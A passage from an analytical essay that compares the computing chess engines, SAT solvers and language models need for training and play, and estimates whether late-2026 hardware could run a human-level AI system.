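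Its search also suited a network that sometimes made large mistakes. Silver and colleagues explain in their 2017 paper that minimax can carry the largest error to the root of the search tree, because it selects the most extreme scores. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values, so errors tend to cancel out. At the time, alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those using faster, handwritten evaluation rules.

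### NNUE

A much smaller kind of network overcame this problem. Yu Nasu introduced NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) for shogi in 2018, and Stockfish adopted it in 2020. It lets an engine combine learned evaluation with very fast alpha-beta search.

NNUE saves computation because one move changes very little on the board. Stockfish's first NNUE network had 40,960 possible inputs for each side, each of which recorded that a certain piece stood on a certain square while that side's king stood on another. The first layer turned these inputs into 256 totals for each side. Multiplying every input by its weights and adding the results would have taken about 42 million operations. But at most 30 inputs per side were active at once, so adding up only their weights took about 15,000. An ordinary move removed one input and added another, so the program could update its previous totals with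 about 1,000 additions and subtractions. It recalculated a side's totals from scratch only when that side's king moved.

The remaining layers were tiny and took about 35,000 operations, for a total of about 36,000 per position. That is close to Deep Blue's 40,000 instructions and about a hundred-thousandth of AlphaZero's arithmetic. Later versions have wider first layers, so updating those layers instead of recalculating them saves even more computation.

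NNUE also learned its judgements from search. Ruoss and colleagues report that it was trained on scores from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human chess knowledge. Stockfish with NNUE has done well against larger networks. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list that gives Stockfish an Elo rating of 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, 3444. A 400-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 91%. But Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that Leela beat Stockfish in three online tournaments after adopting a new network, which added over 100 points to its strength.

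### Play without search

Turning off the search shows how much the network has learned. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for its network alone. The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat a professional in 2015, which was rated 3,144. But the 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would score only about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

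Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a neural network could play chess by judging moves directly. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these scores. To play, the network scores each legal move separately, and the program chooses the best without examining the opponent's replies.

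The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Without search, it also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero searching with 400 simulations per move. Memorization can't explain this, because fewer than 2% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

The same network rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lower rating: people often resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups of players rarely meet, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In the researchers' own tournament, Stockfish 16, given about 1.5 seconds per position, rated 636 points higher than the network. With that rating gap, the network would score about 2.5% against Stockfish.

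The network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves all looked completely winning, it could switch between plans without ever delivering checkmate. The researchers therefore used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves when both programs gave all five a chance of winning above 99%. They also added a check for repeated positions, since the network's input did not include earlier moves. The 2895 rating is for the network with both additions, neither of which supplies the skill needed to reach a winning position.

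Later networks play as well with much less computing. The Leela network in *Chessformer* treats each square as a separate input and learns how squares relate to one another, instead of reading the board as a line of text. It was tested using only its move probabilities, with one evaluation per position. It rated 2374, 75 points above the 270-million-parameter network in the same tournament, with about 1/56 of the arithmetic. A similar Leela network won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

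Search still makes networks like these much stronger. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a chess network's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. Tenfold increases in search added about 320 points on average, but the last added only 137.

A network that plays "without search" may still look ahead. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence that a Leela network had learned to plan, so some of the calculation may happen inside its layers. This fits a finding by Ruoss and colleagues that networks with the same number of parameters generally played better with more layers, up to about 16. A fixed number of layers limits how much a network can calculate this way, while a search can continue until time runs out.

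### Computing per move

The table converts each system's play into operations. It rests on these assumptions:

- Deep Blue, Stockfish 8 and AlphaZero at match speed have three minutes per move.
- One processor instruction counts as one operation, although the two are not really equivalent.
- Networks that score every legal move do so for 30 moves.
- Stockfish 16 runs on one core, examines a million positions a second and takes 36,000 operations for each.
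- The older Leela network applies 30 convolutional layers, each with 768 channels, at all 64 squares.

The Chessformer figure is twice the published one, which counts a multiplication and an addition as a single operation.

| System | Positions or moves judged | Operations for each | Operations per move | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | Beat Kasparov |
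| Stockfish 8 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10³ | 2.4 × 10¹³ | Lost to AlphaZero |
| AlphaZero, match speed | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | Beat Stockfish 8 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 400 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2470 (T) |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1777 (T) |
| Older Leela, 400 simulations | 400 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹² | 2858 (T) |
| Older Leela, move probabilities only | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2292 (T) |
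| 270-million-parameter transformer | 30 | 4.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 2299 (T) |
| Chessformer, move probabilities only | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2374 (other tournament) |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁴ | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2935 (T) |

Ratings from different pools of players are not comparable. Those marked T come from a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, who warn that even these programs differ in their training and in the information they are given about earlier moves. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same transformers by their games against Stockfish. The largest was rated 2505, and a version with half as many parameters was rated 2584. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) also warns that ratings from games between programs are on a different scale from ratings from games against people on Lichess.

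In the T ratings, the 270-million-parameter transformer and AlphaZero with 400 simulations do almost the same amount of arithmetic, but AlphaZero is rated 171 points higher. The transformer does as much arithmetic without searching because it is larger and evaluates every legal move. The older Leela network matches its strength with about a 65th of the arithmetic, so a large part of the transformer's arithmetic is due to its design rather than to playing without search.

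Stockfish 16 is the strongest of these systems and does less arithmetic than most of them. It uses about 1/150 as many operations as Leela with 400 simulations but is rated 77 points higher. The estimate for Stockfish could be off by a factor of several, and it would still use fewer operations than Leela. Both Stockfish versions use far less computation than Deep Blue, and a modern version can play extremely well even on a processor from 1994.

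### Trading training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to try to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex suited the experiment because Jones could change the size of the board, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

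With search fixed at 64 positions per move, ten times as much training compute raised a network's rating by about 500 Elo until it approached perfect play. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions on the 9 × 9 board. To keep the same playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about 15 times less computing during play, down to the minimum of one position. If T is training compute and t is the computing per move, then at equal strength

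t = k × T^(−1.18)

where k depends on the strength required, and 1.18 is log₁₀ 15.

For example, suppose a network takes 10¹⁶ FLOP to train and 10⁹ FLOP per move. A network trained with ten times as much compute would need only about 7 × 10⁷ FLOP per move to play equally well. After about 100 million moves, the savings would equal the extra 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of training. For a network that will play m moves, the total compute is T + m × t, where T is the training compute and t is the compute per move. This total is lowest when training takes about 1.2 times as much compute as all the play together. A program built for a single match should therefore rely on search, while one that millions of people will use should be trained more.

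Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation during one could so easily replace computation during the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's evaluation of every position that might arise.

The exact rate may not hold elsewhere, because Jones used small networks on small boards, where perfect play set a ceiling that open-ended work doesn't have. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, also simple board games. In chess, *CHSM8* reports that another recent network gained about 310 points from search that made each move take 30 times as long. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gained less from each further increase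 in search. The general trade-off seems more reliable than the figure of 15. Jones's experiment also can't show how much training long reasoning can replace in language models.

### The training bill

Computing per move leaves out most of what it took to create these networks. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours to play its 44 million training games of chess. The 2017 paper gives 40 milliseconds for each move's 800 simulations, which implies about 4 billion moves if each TPU handled one move at a time. That works out at 92 plies per game, a realistic length. The total is

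4 × 10⁹ moves × 800 simulations × 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOP ≈ 10²² FLOP.

Adjusting the network used about 2.9 billion positions. Each position took three times as much computing as an evaluation, so this step used only 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.3% of the total. Nearly all the computing went into producing games to learn from. Monroe and colleagues avoided this computing by training their network on existing games, but an earlier Leela network had already played those games with a search of 600 positions per move.

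A V100 at peak speed would need over three years to do 10²² FLOP. Spread over 60 million moves, or about a million games, the training would add about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to each move, more than 100 times what AlphaZero uses for 400 simulations. But a human player may need as much computation to learn the game. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a grandmaster who studied four hours a day for 20 years would use about 10²³ FLOP, though they would learn from far fewer games.

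The "searchless" transformer depended on search in a different way. Stockfish's scoring of its training data would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. But Stockfish is so efficient that this amounts to only about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the assumptions in the table. Training the transformer on those scores took

6 × 270 million × 79 tokens × 41 billion examples ≈ 5 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or nearly 200 times as much. The search supplied knowledge that the network could not have found for itself, but it was a small part of the bill.

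Neither total includes research compute. According to a Stockfish project figure cited by Monroe and colleagues, the project continually uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. At 3 billion instructions a second per core, every thousand cores carry out about 10²⁰ instructions a year. Stockfish needs very little compute to play partly because of these experiments, most of which probably don't lead to an improvement.

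### From games to other intellectual work

Paul Christiano's remark that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play superhuman chess holds for some programs but not others. Byrnes compared the number of parameters in a network with a honey bee's billion synapses, but this count doesn't show how often a program uses its parameters. Carlsmith's values for spike rates and FLOP per spike, which come from larger brains, imply 10⁸ to 10¹¹ FLOP/s for a billion synapses. AlphaZero at match speed did 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is at least 2,000 times as much and twice what Byrnes considers enough for a human brain.

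The claim fits Stockfish 16 better. If it spread the 5.4 × 10¹⁰ operations in the table over a three-minute move, it would need about 3 × 10⁸ operations a second, near the bottom of the bee's range. It would almost certainly still be superhuman, since it was rated 636 points above a network that played blitz at grandmaster level against people.

A human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do about 3 million times as much computing in those three minutes. Stockfish still plays better, so the efficiency e in the condition M × e ≥ s × C can be in the millions for a single task, although only part of a player's brain is working on the game. For McCarthy's view of 1970s computers to be right, software would need to be similarly efficient at everything else.

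One advantage chess has over most work is that its rules are exact. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of them, so its search could compute exactly what position each move would produce. If a program could predict each step of a business negotiation with 95% accuracy, it would predict 12 steps in a row correctly only about 54% of the time, and 40 steps about 13%. A deep search would mostly examine situations that will never happen.

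Programs can also simulate games very quickly. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Biologists can't run experiments nearly that fast. Every chess game ends in a win, draw or loss, so a program can learn from each game without anyone's judgement. By contrast, it may take years to find out whether a research idea is good, and even then experts may disagree.

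Some work outside games also has exact rules or clear results, at least in part. A program can check a formal mathematical proof exactly, and tests can show whether computer code works in the cases they cover. Programs can also learn to predict the effects of their actions. DeepMind's MuZero did this to plan moves in chess and Go, instead of using the rules to simulate them. But the games it trained on had exact rules and clear results.

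These differences make it harder to train a system than to run one. A network that judges moves directly needs a simulator for training but not for play. If someone could train a similar network for science, running it might take little compute, so Christiano could still be right that a brain the size of a crow's could do science well. But science lacks fast simulation and clear scores, which would make such a network harder to find, and we can't infer from chess that one exists. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) warned in *AlphaZero* that systems with one highly developed skill often fail when the task changes even slightly.

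Chess programs also need little computation partly because they only play chess. NNUE's shortcuts depend on each move changing only a few inputs, so a general system can't use them for every kind of work. *CHSM8* tested a language model that reasons about chess in words. The model drew 12 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and won none. Its developers had trained it on chess problems instead of whole games, so the result is a poor measure of what language models could achieve. A general system could also run Stockfish whenever it needed to play chess, but it could do the same for other work only where someone had already written an equally efficient program.

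## How much hardware better software has replaced

Stockfish and Deep Blue differ in both program and machine, so comparing them doesn't separate software progress from hardware progress. A fairer test runs an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine. Replacing only the old program or only the old machine then shows how much each has improved. If the new program lets the old machine do something that no program could do when the machine was new, the machine was already fast enough and only the software was missing.

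### Chess at the speed of a 1994 processor

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play chess as well as Kasparov. He used Stockfish 8, which evaluates positions with handwritten rules, and simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions it could examine in a game. Stockfish played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs, which let him place the results on a common Elo scale. He used old speed tests of Stockfish and other programs to convert each limit into a processor speed and a year. He puts the error in the speeds at about 20%, and the dates could be off by up to two years.

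At about 100,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), the speed of a 2019 computer, Stockfish 8 rated about 3400. On slower hardware, its rating fell below 3000 at a few thousand MIPS and below Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS. Intel's 100-megahertz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, reaches 70 MIPS. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

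Hippke compared these results with the best programs of each year on the home computers of the time. Where the gap was largest, the old programs reached the same strength slightly more than ten years later than Stockfish 8 could have, on machines 100 to 1,000 times as fast. A comparison with Deep Blue gives a much larger ratio. Deep Blue did the work of up to 8 × 10¹² instructions a second, about 118,000 times as many as 68 MIPS. But its designers had special chips and wanted the strongest machine they could build, while programmers writing for home computers had to make do with little computing power. Hippke's figure of 100 to 1,000 is therefore the better guide to how much software improved.

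Better software saves less hardware on very slow machines. On computers with a 386 processor, the generation before the 486, Stockfish 8 had less of an advantage over the programs of the time. Hippke's explanation is that a very slow machine can't do much with any program. When he repeated the experiment in 2021, halving Stockfish's time from 90 to 45 seconds a game lowered its rating by only 14 points, but at the shortest times each halving lowered it by around 300, a rate that would soon eliminate its lead. Hippke doubted that later programs would ever save more than a factor of 1,000 on the 486, although Stockfish had already gained about another 150 points at modern speeds by August 2020.

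The neural program Leela Chess Zero did worse on old hardware. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, a level Stockfish 8 reached with about half the computing. Leela lost more strength as processors got slower, and some old machines might not be able to run its larger networks at all. Hippke concluded that if human-level AI depends on specialised chips or large memories, most of the world's existing computers can't contribute to a hardware overhang, however much computing power they have in total.

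### Whether newer programs only suit newer computers

In 2021 Paul Christiano asked how much of the progress in chess programs came from adapting them to bigger computers. Developers test on the machines they have and keep the changes that help there. Some of those changes may help only when a program can search deeply, and would be useless on an old computer such as a 486. Christiano wanted old and new programs tested at both old and new speeds, with only as much memory as an old machine had and no stored openings or endgames.

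Hippke attempted the missing half of the comparison in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He first ran an old version of Rebel, one of the strongest chess programs between 1980 and 2005, against a then-current version of Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. From the programs' published ratings, he estimated that Rebel would draw about one game in 2,200.

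He then compared two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good processor costing under $1,000 could examine about 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, an eightfold gain. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Over those eight years, software contributed five doublings and hardware three, so software accounted for about 63% of the progress.

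Hippke worked out the shares from ratings instead. Eight times as much computing raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The two versions were 379 points apart on a rating list of many programs and 631 points apart in Stockfish's tests against itself, which exaggerate differences. He divided 189 by each gap and credited hardware with 30% to 50% of the progress. But both gaps seem to compare the versions at equal speed, which would leave out the gain from faster hardware. Adding the 189 points to each gap gives hardware a share of 33% or 23%.

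All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different result. Stockfish 13 also had an NNUE network, which Stockfish 3 lacked, so part of the saving came from learned evaluation.

The chess engine Stockfish normally uses 128 megabytes of memory, which was possible but unusual on a 486, and changing the amount alters its rating by only a few points. Opening books also add little. Endgame tables add about 50 points, but the complete tables for up to seven pieces fill 140 terabytes.

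Hippke ran the match between Stockfish versions only at modern speeds, so it can't fully answer Christiano's question. The 2020 experiment answers part of it. Stockfish 8 kept a large advantage at the speed of a 486, so not all of its improvements were adaptations to fast machines. Its advantage was smaller on a 386, which suggests that some of them were.

### Twenty years of logic solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new SAT solvers on both old and new computers. A SAT solver decides whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Each extra variable doubles the number of settings, so a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. Solvers guess some values, follow the consequences and back up when they reach a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, the leading solvers have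 also identified which guesses caused the contradiction and added a rule that rules out that combination.

The old machine was a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III, and the new one was a 2019 server running at 3 gigahertz. Fichte and colleagues chose three old solvers, released between 1996 and 2003, and three new ones, released between 2016 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. Raising the memory to one gigabyte made very little difference to the solvers they tested. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

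| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26% | 40% |
| New solvers | 47% | 96% |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better than old solvers on the new machine, but both groups solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group could solve. On these problems, about two decades of better software helped roughly as much as two decades of better hardware.

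New solvers alone raised the share of problems solved by about 21 percentage points and the new machine alone by 14, but both together raised it by 69. This fits the view that hardware and software multiply each other's value. However, Fichte and colleagues chose problems that modern solvers could mostly finish and old ones often couldn't, which makes the combined gain look larger. Developers had also tuned solvers on the same problems, which may have favoured the newer ones.

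The results for individual solvers give more support to Christiano's worry. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new machine, 195, but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old machine, 77. That was fewer than the 93 that Siege, from 2003, solved on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues could not fully explain MapleSat19's drop, but suspected that heavy tuning to modern hardware was one cause. The new machine also helped some old solvers much more than others. Siege went from 37 problems to 93, while Grasp, from 1996, went only from 73 to 76.

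Whether hardware beats software can also depend on which programs represent each period. The computer scientist Donald Knuth programmed solvers using methods from several periods in a uniform style. His solver that learns from contradictions solved 31 problems on the old machine. His solver for the older method solved 45 on the new machine if another program simplified the formulas first, but only 4 otherwise.

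### Yearly savings in training

The chess and SAT experiments measure the computing needed to run a program. Researchers who study neural networks usually measure how much less computing developers need each year to train a network to the same performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training a network to recognise images as well as AlexNet took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, which means the computing needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Over the same period, hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient.

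Language models are harder to compare because tests quickly become too easy, so old and new models rarely take the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score. They then assumed that a model's score follows

score = k × ln F + b

where F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b represents the quality of its methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within each generation differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times.

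This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The first two generations of Llama imply yearly savings by factors of 5 and 4, and the third implies a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports much faster progress. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher tracked the smallest training run that had reached it so far. Between 2023 and 2025, the size of that run fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a factor of about 60 in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

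Part of the gap arises because Scher and Ho and colleagues measured different things. Scher measured how fast developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. Those developers know the level is possible, may know how the leader reached it, and can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues tried to measure progress among the leading models and left out those they knew to be distilled. Scher included distilled models because developers will normally use existing models to build new ones. Including them is reasonable for predicting how quickly a capability will spread, but less useful for predicting how soon the first human-level system could arrive, because nobody can distil a system that doesn't exist yet.

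Scher's method is also very sensitive to individual models. At one capability level, it estimated that the training compute needed fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a more extreme example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through those two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year. It is more likely that Grok 4's developers used more compute than they needed.

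Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the study by Ho and colleagues, suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 had inflated Scher's results in the same way. Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, so Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers tune newer models more closely to the tests, test questions may leak into training data, and newer models use more computation when they answer. He agreed that the older estimate of 3 times a year was too low for catching up.

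| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading language models, without known distilled ones | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Scher | Smallest training run at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI | A judgement based on several studies | 10 times (2 to 50) |

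### Savings that grow with scale

All these language-model estimates either assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing in small and large training runs, or have too little data to question that assumption. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it by training small networks and comparing modern transformers with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

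Ho and others estimated that better methods reduced the training compute needed for language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. A later study tested a set of these improvements in small training runs and found that together they reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the savings from each improvement on its own had predicted 21.7, so their savings partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, for splitting text into tokens and for using only part of a network at a time brought the total to about 76.

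Gundlach and colleagues explained most of the remaining gap by letting the saving depend on the size of the training run. The saving is the old method's compute divided by the compute the new method needs to match its performance. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level that took more compute for both. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, and estimated a saving of 352 times for an early transformer. By this estimate, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would perform as well as an early transformer trained with 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

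A better balance between network size and the amount of training data cut the computation needed by another factor of 3.7, and the other improvements cut it by a factor of 2.6. Multiplying all the savings gives about 3,400, close to the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues report. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the progress came from the move to transformers and the better balance, both of which save more in larger training runs.

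The comparison between software and hardware depends on the size of the training run. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would have provided. Software improved far more for the largest runs. The yearly rate of software progress also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Modern transformers that use part of the network at a time gain 63% a year over an LSTM as training runs grow, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about two times. Developers can therefore record rapid software progress simply by using an existing method in larger runs.

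The size of these effects is uncertain. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend across about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning.

Epoch AI thinks that better data also explains much of the progress. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 10-fold each year, it would have fallen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems far more than changes in the networks' design could account for. Developers now filter their data much more carefully and generate some of it with other models. Larger training runs can't explain why capabilities kept improving in a recent year when training compute grew little.

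### What the same performance leaves out

A model that takes less compute to train may cost more to run. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth as much compute to train and did better on tests. But it cost more to use, because the price per token was about the same and its answers contained many more tokens. Scher counted only training, and argued that the price of running a model usually matters less than whether it can do a task at all. That may be true of a single cyberattack, one of his examples, but the price matters more for a system that does a full-time job, because it has to run all day.

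The measured saving also usually leaves out the computing used to train other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the original BERT with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on, so anyone starting without BERT would have to train both models.

These figures leave out some improvements. Gundlach and colleagues mention Flash Attention, which makes transformers faster without reducing the number of operations, and training a model to follow instructions, which makes it far more useful without making its initial training more efficient. Models with equal test scores can also differ in ordinary use. If developers mainly improve the skills that tests measure, they save less computing on everything else than the scores suggest.

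The figures for training can't be added to those for chess and SAT, which cover the computation needed to run a finished program. A tenfold reduction in training computation doesn't establish whether M × e ≥ s × C, the condition for running a human-level system, is met. It matters for the separate question of whether developers have enough hardware to produce such a system.

### From past savings to an overhang today

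Later software that needs less computation can show that an old machine was fast enough. If Hippke's conversion of speeds is right, chess had a hardware overhang in 1994, because a desktop computer's M was large enough to match Kasparov but the programs' efficiency e was too low. Fichte and colleagues needed no conversion, because they ran new solvers on an actual 1999 computer. The new solvers solved problems there that the old ones could not.

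Hippke also predicted that future programs would probably use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently. He based this on chess alone, though he was interested in studying problems such as speech and image recognition in the same way. Even if the prediction is right for AI in general, it gives only a ratio, not the amount of computing a human-level system needs. Chess had a known starting point because programs could already play well in 1994. If a human-level system would need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with present methods, a thousandfold reduction would bring this to 10¹⁶, the peak speed of 100 V100s. If it would need 10²⁴, the same reduction would leave 10²¹, about ten times the nominal peak of a cluster of 100,000 recent AI chips.

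People in 1994 might also have been unable to develop a chess program that could play at Kasparov's level on their computers. The Stockfish project tests its improvements on thousands of processor cores. If each core runs 3 billion instructions a second, a thousand cores are equivalent to about 43,000 of the 486 processors on which Stockfish can play at that level. Some of Stockfish's ideas need little testing, and a programmer who knew them could have written a much better program in 1994. But at least part of its efficiency comes from experiments on machines that did not exist then.

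The problem may be worse for neural networks. If a method's advantage appears only in large training runs, researchers with small computers may test it, see little benefit and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing could therefore hold back the discovery of better methods as well as their use. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances, which found that the largest ones had needed a great deal of computing to develop and test.

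OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b shows how hard it can be to tell what older hardware could have done with better software. Epoch AI reports that the model took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. The computers that trained GPT-3 in 2020 could therefore have handled its training run. But if gpt-oss-20b learned partly from text written by larger models, developers in 2020 would have had to train those models first, and the same computers might not have been enough.

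## Whether existing machines could run a human-level system

The third premise of the argument is that machines with a capacity above sC exist. As of late 2026, this is almost certainly true if only arithmetic matters. A single data-centre chip matches the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the brain's tasks, and the largest AI cluster is about a million times as fast. But memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic, and a large enough machine may cost far more than a human worker.

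### The machines of late 2026

The fastest scientific supercomputer is LineShine, in Shenzhen. It took first place in the main supercomputer ranking in June 2026 and still held it in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). It has about 22,000 nodes with two processors each, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). It works four times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with the 64-bit numbers that scientists usually need.

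AI companies have built much larger machines. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, would reach 1.1 million units in July 2026. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports a November count of 2.12 million units for Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene together. This fits the projection, because Epoch AI had expected about a million units at Abilene.

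The table also includes two individual data-centre chips and Nvidia's RTX 4090, the gaming card Byrnes chose for his estimate. The MI355X figures come partly from Lux, a new American supercomputer. Its roughly 4,000 chips together reach 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), so each chip reaches about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The memory figures for Colossus 2 are based on 1.1 million H100s, a simplification of its real mix of chips.

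| Machine | Peak FLOP/s | Memory | Bytes read from memory per second | Multiple of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 8.3 × 10¹³ (32-bit) | 24 GB | 10¹² | 0.08 |
| Nvidia H100 | 10¹⁵ (16-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 × 10¹² | 1 |
| AMD MI355X | 5 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 288 GB | 8 × 10¹² | 5 |
| LineShine | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ (64-bit), 1.1 × 10¹⁹ (16-bit) | 13,000 TB, of which 1,500 TB is fast | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ (fast memory) | 11,000 (16-bit) |
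| Colossus 2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ (16-bit) | 88,000 TB | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 million |

A hundred H100s reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range for the computing speed needed to perform the brain's tasks. Colossus 2 just passes 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought it unlikely that those tasks require more than that. With 16-bit numbers, Colossus 2 is about 100 times as fast as LineShine. The newer RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory and reads it nearly twice as fast as the 4090 does, but this doesn't change the comparisons much.

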